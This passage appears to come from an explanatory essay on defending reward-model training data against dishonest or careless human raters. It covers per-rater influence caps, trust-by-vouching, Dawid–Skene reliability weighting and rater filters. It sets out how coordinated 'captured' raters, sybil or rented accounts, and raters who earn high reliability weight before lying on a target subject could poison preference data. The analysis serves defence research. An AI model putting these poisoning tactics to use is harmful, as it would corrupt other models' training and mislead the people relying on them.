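Raters also use scales differently. One may rarely go above 7, while another gives 10 to anything acceptable, and they may have rated different items. Allouah and colleagues' full procedure, Mehestan, corrects for this in four steps:

1. It rescales each rater's scores so that their lowest becomes 0 and their highest becomes 1.
2. It compares raters who scored at least two of the same items, to find out how much to stretch or shrink each rater's scale.
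3. It compares scores on shared items again, to find out how far to move each rater's scores up or down.
4. It takes the regularized median of the adjusted scores for each item.

For example, suppose the true values of four answers are −2, −1, 1 and 2. One rater scores the first three −3, −2 and 0, and another scores the last three 0, 4 and 6. The raters agree completely and differ only in the scales they use. After the first step, the first rater's scores are 0, 1/3 and 1, and the second rater's are 0, 2/3 and 1, so they seem to disagree about both answers they share. In the second step, neither scale needs stretching relative to the other. The third step raises the second rater's scores by 1/3 relative to the first rater's. The combined scores are then 0, 1/3, 1 and 4/3, which have the same relative spacing as the true values.

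A captured rater could also try to distort other people's scales in the second and third steps, so Mehestan combines the comparisons with a mean that cuts off extreme values. The cutoff is strict when few raters take part and loosens as more join. Each of these operations uses a limit of $L/7$, which keeps a rater's total effect on any score, direct and indirect, within $L$.

When all raters agree and any two of them have scored at least two items in common, giving those items different scores, Mehestan recovers the true values up to a change of scale if every item has at least

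$$\frac{8}{L}\left(\frac{\text{largest gap between true values}}{\text{smallest gap}}\right)^2$$

raters. For the four answers above and $L = 0.1$, that is 1,280 raters per answer, far more than preference datasets have. The condition is sufficient but may not be necessary.

Allouah and colleagues simulated 150 voters scoring 300 items. Honest voters scored about 8% of the items, while malicious voters scored all of them, using one shared set of random scores. If 5% of voters were malicious, they would supply about 40% of the scores on a typical item. The team measured how closely each method's results correlated with the true values. With $L = 0.1$, Mehestan did only slightly worse than an uncapped version when everyone was honest, and it withstood malicious voters better. The uncapped version did poorly under attack because malicious voters could distort everyone's scales. When honest scores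 were very scarce, however, a plain median of rescaled scores beat Mehestan, which had too few shared items to compare. The simulations didn't include attackers who concentrated on one item.

Mehestan scores items that people have rated, but a reward model must also score new answers. If a reward model could limit each rater's effect on any score to 0.01, the eight captured raters in the drug example could widen the gap between two answers by at most 0.16, no matter how many labels they supplied. With $\beta = 5$, that would multiply the odds of a reassuring answer by about 2.2, compared with 98 under ordinary training.

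### Many accounts

A limit per rater applies to each account, so an attacker who can open 1,000 accounts gets 1,000 times the limit. A random dictatorship would pick one of those accounts 1,000 times as often as it would pick any single account.

*Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2022) describes how Tournesol, a public site where people compare YouTube videos, uses an adapted version of Mehestan and gives accounts different voting weights. Users get full trust if they confirm an email address at an organization that doesn't hand out addresses freely, such as the World Health Organization. These users can then vouch for others, who receive part of their trust.

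A user can create only a limited amount of trust by vouching for others. If a fully trusted user vouches for 100 fake accounts, each gets a trust score of about 0.008, for a total of 0.76. The fake accounts can vouch for further accounts, but Hoang and colleagues prove that one user's vouches can never add more than four times that user's own trust to the system.

Tournesol lets accounts without trust vote, but it caps their combined extra weight on each video at 2 plus a tenth of its raters' total trust. If 30 fully trusted users have publicly rated a video, 1,000 fake accounts get five votes between them, or 0.005 each. An honest newcomer who rates the same video also gets 0.005. If only one trusted user has rated a video, the fake accounts get 2.1 votes and can outvote that user, although a rule with a Lipschitz limit would still cap their total effect on the score at $2.1 \times L$.

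These checks work against accounts that cost nothing to open. They would do much less against rented accounts like those AlgorithmWatch's reporters found for sale, because each belongs to a real person who can pass an identity check. Forty rented accounts would count as 40 raters and could move a score by $40 \times L$. The developer could lower $L$, but that would equally reduce the influence of 40 honest specialists who rated the same answer.

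## Telling a captured rater from a dissenter

A developer who could tell captured raters from honest specialists could remove the captured raters and give the specialists their full weight. Many filters attempt this by removing raters who often disagree with the others, but a short argument suggests that they can't succeed:

1. A filter that uses only votes can judge raters only by comparing their votes with other people's.
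2. Some honest raters regularly disagree with the majority.
3. An attacker can have captured raters vote exactly as those honest raters do.
4. Such a filter must therefore keep both groups or remove both.

Step 3 fails if the attacker wants something that no honest rater wants, or if the attacker doesn't know how honest dissenters vote. Otherwise, telling a captured rater from a dissenter requires changing step 1 by collecting information other than votes.

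### Evidence beyond the votes

Showing raters the same item twice can help a developer find careless raters, who often change their answers. It is less useful for telling captured raters from dissenters, since both have a reason to repeat their answers. A captured rater with written instructions may even be more consistent than an honest one, since the honest raters in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated only 68% of their choices.

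Developers also plant items whose answers they already know. These catch careless raters, but they catch a captured rater only if a planted item concerns the attacker's subject. If 5% of a rater's 65 items are planted, and 0.2% of planted items concern the drug from the earlier example, fewer than one rater in a hundred would see a planted item about it. When raters write their own prompts, none of those prompts are planted. And on a matter of opinion, the "known" answer is the developer's opinion, so the check removes dissenters.

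Unusually fast work is a good sign that a rater is careless, but it may not reveal a captured rater, who has no need to hurry. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, 44 of whom had noticed AI-written answers in their crowdsourced data. Of these, 28 named unusually fast work as a clue.

A good account history is weaker evidence of a rater's reliability than it seems. The careless workers in the Brexit study all had approval rates of at least 98%, and Rizoiu and colleagues explain that task posters are often reluctant to reject bad work. An attacker can also buy an account with a good record. Business Insider found at least 100 Facebook groups selling access to real and fake AI-training accounts, according to an extract in Briefly's *AI training is booming*. Meta removed about 40 groups and pieces of content after the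 reporters contacted it.

A developer could also look for raters who agree with one another suspiciously often, but can only compare raters who labeled the same items. Suppose 40 of 10,000 raters are captured, each rater labels 65 items, and the developer assigns three raters to each item at random. Across the whole dataset, two captured raters would label the same item only about ten times. Frequent agreement also wouldn't prove that raters were captured, because honest people with similar politics agree with one another too.

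Comparing the raters with people outside the project may be more informative. If 2% of a representative sample prefers reassuring answers about a drug but 20% of the project's raters do, something has probably gone wrong with recruitment. This comparison can expose a coalition without identifying its members, but it requires a separate survey on the right subject.

### Weighting raters by reliability

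Instead of removing suspect raters, a developer can give them less weight. Alexander Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the standard method for this in 1979. It treats the true label of each item as unknown and estimates it together with the raters' reliability:

1. Start with the majority label on each item.
2. Treating these labels as true, estimate how often each rater $j$ gives label $k$ when the true label is $t$. Call this $C^{(j)}_{tk}$.
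3. Use these estimates to recalculate the probability of each possible true label on each item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, weighting each possible label by its probability, until the numbers settle.

If $y_{ij}$ is the label rater $j$ gave item $i$, and $\pi_t$ is the estimated share of items whose true label is $t$, then step 3 computes

$$\gamma_{it} = \frac{\pi_t \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_{ij}}}{\sum_s \pi_s \prod_j C^{(j)}_{s,\,y_{ij}}}.$$

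Suppose three raters each judge the same 100 pairs of answers. For simplicity, assume each rater's accuracy is the same on every pair and the two answers in a pair are equally likely to be better.

| Who disagrees with the other two | Items |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 35 |
| Rater 1 | 17 |
| Rater 2 | 24 |
| Rater 3 | 24 |

Judged by the majority labels, the raters are right 83%, 76% and 76% of the time. On the 17 items where rater 1 stands alone, the odds that rater 1 is right are therefore

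$$\frac{0.83/0.17}{(0.76/0.24)^2} \approx 0.49,$$

which is a probability of 33%. After many rounds, the accuracies settle at 95%, 60% and 60%, and the probability rises to 89%. The final labels follow rater 1 on all 100 items.

The pattern of agreement makes this possible. Raters 2 and 3 agree with each other on 52 items, barely more than expected by chance, but each agrees with rater 1 on 59.

Now suppose raters 2 and 3 are captured and follow the same script. Each still agrees with rater 1 on 59 items, but they agree with each other on all 100. Their answer is always the majority label, so the first round estimates their accuracy at 100% and rater 1's at 59%. Further rounds don't change these estimates. The method assumes that raters make errors independently, so it counts the captured raters' agreement as evidence that they are accurate.

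### Reliability methods from 2026

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies the Dawid–Skene method to preference data, then trains with a version of DPO that gives more weight to comparisons on which reliable raters agree. If all raters are equally reliable, a unanimous comparison gets about 1.7 times the weight of a 3–2 split.

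The method improved most of the team's benchmark results. With one small model, DPO's win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, rose from 43.7% to 46.6%, but with another model it fell from 78.2% to 77.1%. On a dataset of 10,461 comparisons by 227 raters, the method raised the share of comparisons classed as ties from 12% to 29%. The team discards ties, so the model never trains on many contested comparisons. Most of the raters with the lowest reliability scores had labeled very few items, which suggests that a low score can reflect inexperience rather than poor judgment.

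The Dawid–Skene method can't weigh raters against each other if every item has only one label. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, avoid this problem by learning each rater's reliability while training the language model. They assume that rater $j$ gives label $y$ to question $Q$ with probability

$$\beta_j\,P_\theta(y \mid Q) + \frac{1-\beta_j}{K},$$

where $P_\theta$ is the model's own prediction, $K$ is the number of possible labels and $\beta_j$ is the rater's reliability, between 0 and 1. A rater with $\beta_j = 0$ guesses at random, and that rater's labels no longer affect the model. The table shows test accuracy when several raters labeled each item.

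| Dataset and raters | All labels, unweighted | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | REALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal attacks on Wikipedia, real raters | 84.6% | 84.9% | 91.6% | 93.5% |
| Toxic comments on Wikipedia, real raters | 70.8% | 66.6% | 69.9% | 73.1% |
| Science questions with four choices, simulated raters | 44.9% | 43.0% | 19.4% | 56.6% |
| Physical reasoning with two choices, simulated raters | 48.1% | 39.3% | 35.1% | 64.8% |

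For the tests with real raters, the team chose the workers who agreed most and least with checked answers, so rater quality varied more than it would in an ordinary workforce. On a fourth real dataset, labeled by trained raters of similar quality, REALM made almost no difference.

In the simulations, one rater was right 90% of the time and two were right 10% of the time. Majority voting and Dawid–Skene did worse than using all the labels without weights. On the four-choice questions, Dawid–Skene did worse than random guessing because the two bad raters skewed its estimates toward the wrong answers.

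REALM probably withstands an unreliable majority because it starts with a language model that can already answer some science questions, so the reliable rater's labels fit the model's predictions better. On a question of taste, REALM could favor raters whose opinions match the model's initial answers. It also performs poorly when there are only two possible labels, the usual format for preference data. In a test with one label per item and nine bad raters out of ten, its accuracy on the two-choice questions was 43.6%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

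Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, go further by letting a rater's weight become negative. Their method, TriTrust, assumes that rater $j$ prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability $\sigma\big(\alpha_j(r(y)-r(y'))\big)$. A positive $\alpha_j$ counts the rater's votes as cast, zero ignores them, and a negative value reverses them.

If every score $r$ and every weight $\alpha_j$ in the formula changes sign, the predicted votes stay the same, so the data can't show whether the majority is honest and the minority hostile, or the reverse. TriTrust resolves this by starting with equal trust in every rater, which lets the larger group determine the scores it learns. It learned the right scores in all 200 simulated runs with three reliable raters and one hostile one, but never with one reliable rater and three hostile ones. Byzantine Spectral Ranking likewise requires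 that fewer than half of the voters be hostile.

Hosseini and colleagues tested TriTrust on simulated robot tasks, which have a correct score. On questions of taste, it could reverse a minority's votes. If a fifth of raters consistently preferred blunt answers and the rest preferred gentle ones, it could count each vote for bluntness as a vote for gentleness.

None of these tests included a coalition that manipulated its ratings on one subject and rated honestly on the rest. The first two teams studied careless, mistaken or inconsistent raters. Hosseini and colleagues simulated hostile raters, but these mostly reversed their preferences everywhere, which makes them much easier to find.

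### Earning a high weight first

An attacker can exploit reliability weights by having captured raters match the estimated true label more often than honest raters do. Suppose honest raters give their own opinions and match it 80% of the time, while captured raters guess what most people would say and match it 90% of the time. In the simplified Dawid–Skene example, raters who are 80% accurate each multiply the odds of the answer they choose by 4, and raters who are 90% accurate multiply them by 9. Two captured raters then outvote three honest ones, because $9^2 = 81$ is greater than $4^3 = 64$.

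Captured raters lose very little trust by using this influence. If they lie on 1% of their items, their measured accuracy falls from 90% to 89.1%, and two of them still outvote three honest raters, by about 67 to 64. In the TriTrust simulations, raters who gave hostile answers a quarter or half of the time ended up with a weight near zero or slightly above it. A rater who lied on only 1% of items would probably keep nearly full trust.

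A developer could estimate reliability separately for each subject. One version of REALM estimates it separately for each task. But on a rare subject, captured raters may supply most of the labels, and the estimates would then favor them over the honest raters.

### When a hundred raters behave like eight

Raters who have never met can agree as closely as a coalition if they all ask the same chatbot. Velutharambath and colleagues cite two estimates of how common chatbot use is. Veselovsky and colleagues estimated in 2023 that 30% to 40% of crowdworkers used language models to produce text. Zhang and colleagues (not the Community Alignment team) reported in 2025 that 34% of participants on Prolific, a recruitment site, said they used them for open-ended questions. In Velutharambath and colleagues' own survey, nine of the 155 researchers admitted using AI to fill in parts of it.

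These figures are for written answers and may not apply to preference ratings, where a rater only has to click. But a rater can easily copy a chatbot's choice, and a click has no writing style to reveal the copying. Of the 44 researchers who noticed AI-written answers, 28 recognized a typical style and 14 noticed that different workers' answers were very similar. Of these signs, only similarity could show up in clicks, and only if raters judged the same items.

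If 34 raters in a panel of 100 always copy the same chatbot's answer, and the chatbot is wrong as often as a person, the average correlation between two raters' errors is about 0.11. By the formula for correlated errors given earlier, averaging the panel's 100 votes then reduces random error only as much as averaging about eight independent votes would. If the 34 divide as evenly as possible among three chatbots with unrelated errors, the equivalent number of independent votes rises to about 22.

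Reliability weighting can make this worse. Raters who use the same chatbot tend to agree with each other, like the two captured raters with a shared script, so the Dawid–Skene method may give them extra weight. A developer could plant items that popular chatbots are known to get wrong and look for raters who repeat the error, but the developer would have to update the items as the chatbots improved.

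Shared instructions have a similar effect. Anthropic's 2022 team let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, but Coyne points out that the team also kept a Slack channel for discussing hard cases, which made the raters' judgments less independent. Someone who changed one sentence in a labeling manual could influence every honest rater who followed it. Measures of agreement wouldn't reveal the change, because the raters would still agree with each other. When one labeling firm serves several developers, a mistake in how it trains or screens raters can affect all their models.

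### A filter that changes the answer

Removing unreliable raters can change the result even if nobody is dishonest. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, studied inconsistent raters in two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests were. The team proposes four measures of consistency, which compare a rater's judgments of:

- the same item at different times
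- the same request in different words
- the same two answers in reverse order
- different items that involve the same value

They tested the first two on the existing data. In PRISM, they found 683 cases where one person had rated two nearly identical items, and in 20% of them the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One rater scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, they compared three pairs of requests that asked for the same thing in different words. The two scores in a pair differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 in 17%.

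Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's harm label on 18.6% of prompts. It also made the labels stricter, because the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average.

The stricter labels may not be more accurate, because the scale may explain some of the difference. A rater who scores almost every worrying request near 100 has little room to vary, while a rater with moderate views can easily vary by 15 points. A filter for inconsistency could therefore remove moderate raters more often. Ghafouri and colleagues haven't tested whether the filtered data produce a better reward model. They found that inconsistency persisted among raters who passed attention checks, and that neither demographics nor political views predicted it well.

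### Who sets the filter

Filtering out raters can change the result of a close vote. If a panel of 101 raters prefers A by 53 to 48, and a filter removes eight of A's supporters and two of B's, B wins by 46 to 45. Someone who chooses the filter's threshold after seeing the votes has much the same power as an attacker who edits votes after the count, and can describe the decision as quality control. Someone who writes the planted answers can remove every rater who disagrees with those answers, so bribing that person might cost an attacker less than bribing a hundred raters.

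The Brexit study shows how an ordinary filter can favor one kind of answer. Rizoiu and colleagues classed workers as malicious if they agreed with the majority less than 25% of the time. They later accepted only workers with at least 50% agreement over 20 or more earlier labels, and dropped any post on which fewer than five of eight workers agreed. In the final dataset, 78% of posts were neither for nor against Brexit, so a worker who always clicked "neither" would have agreed with the majority that often and passed both tests for workers.

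Pro-Brexit posts were harder to classify. Before the last filter, workers agreed with the majority label 62% of the time on these posts, compared with 76% on neutral ones, so the rule for dropping disputed posts probably removed a larger share of the pro-Brexit ones. The researchers had a good reason for the rule, because they wanted clear examples to train a classifier, but someone with a political motive could have chosen the same rule.

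A developer can limit this power by choosing the filter before seeing the votes and publishing how many results it changes. Coyne warns of a related problem he calls "responsibility laundering", in which a company attributes a model's behavior to its raters while still controlling whose judgments count.

### Strict filtering or dissent

The case for strict filtering is strongest where mistakes are dangerous and answers can be checked. An unsafe drug dose is still unsafe if a minority of raters approves of it. When raters stand in for the developer, disagreeing with the developer is an error, so the InstructGPT team preferred applicants who agreed with its own labels at least 75% of the time. Lenient filtering also doesn't necessarily protect minorities. A coalition posing as a minority can outvote its real members, and so can careless raters if there are enough of them. In the REALM tests,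 ignoring unreliable raters recovered much of the accuracy lost because of their labels.

A filter that removes unusual raters may mainly remove honest dissenters. An attacker who knows about the filter can tell captured raters to vote with the majority on everything except the target, while honest dissenters don't disguise their views. The dissenters may also know something that the majority doesn't. If only 3% of raters recognize a phrase as an insult to their community, a filter based on agreement can remove the people who could have warned the developer. And if the raters are supposed to represent the public, their authority depends on the developer not choosing them for their agreement. Coyne argues that measures of agreement are inappropriate in that case.

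The argument about disguise is hard to answer where capture is the main worry, because a filter based on disagreement stops careless raters much more reliably than patient attackers. The case for checking facts still holds, since a developer can use a planted question about a drug dose to catch a false answer however well the rater behaves elsewhere. Coyne recommends dividing annotation into separate questions and handling each according to the role raters play in it. A developer could then have pharmacists check answers about doses, and leave questions of tone or humor to a representative sample with a cap on each person's influence. This approach doesn't require anyone to decide which dissenters are sincere.
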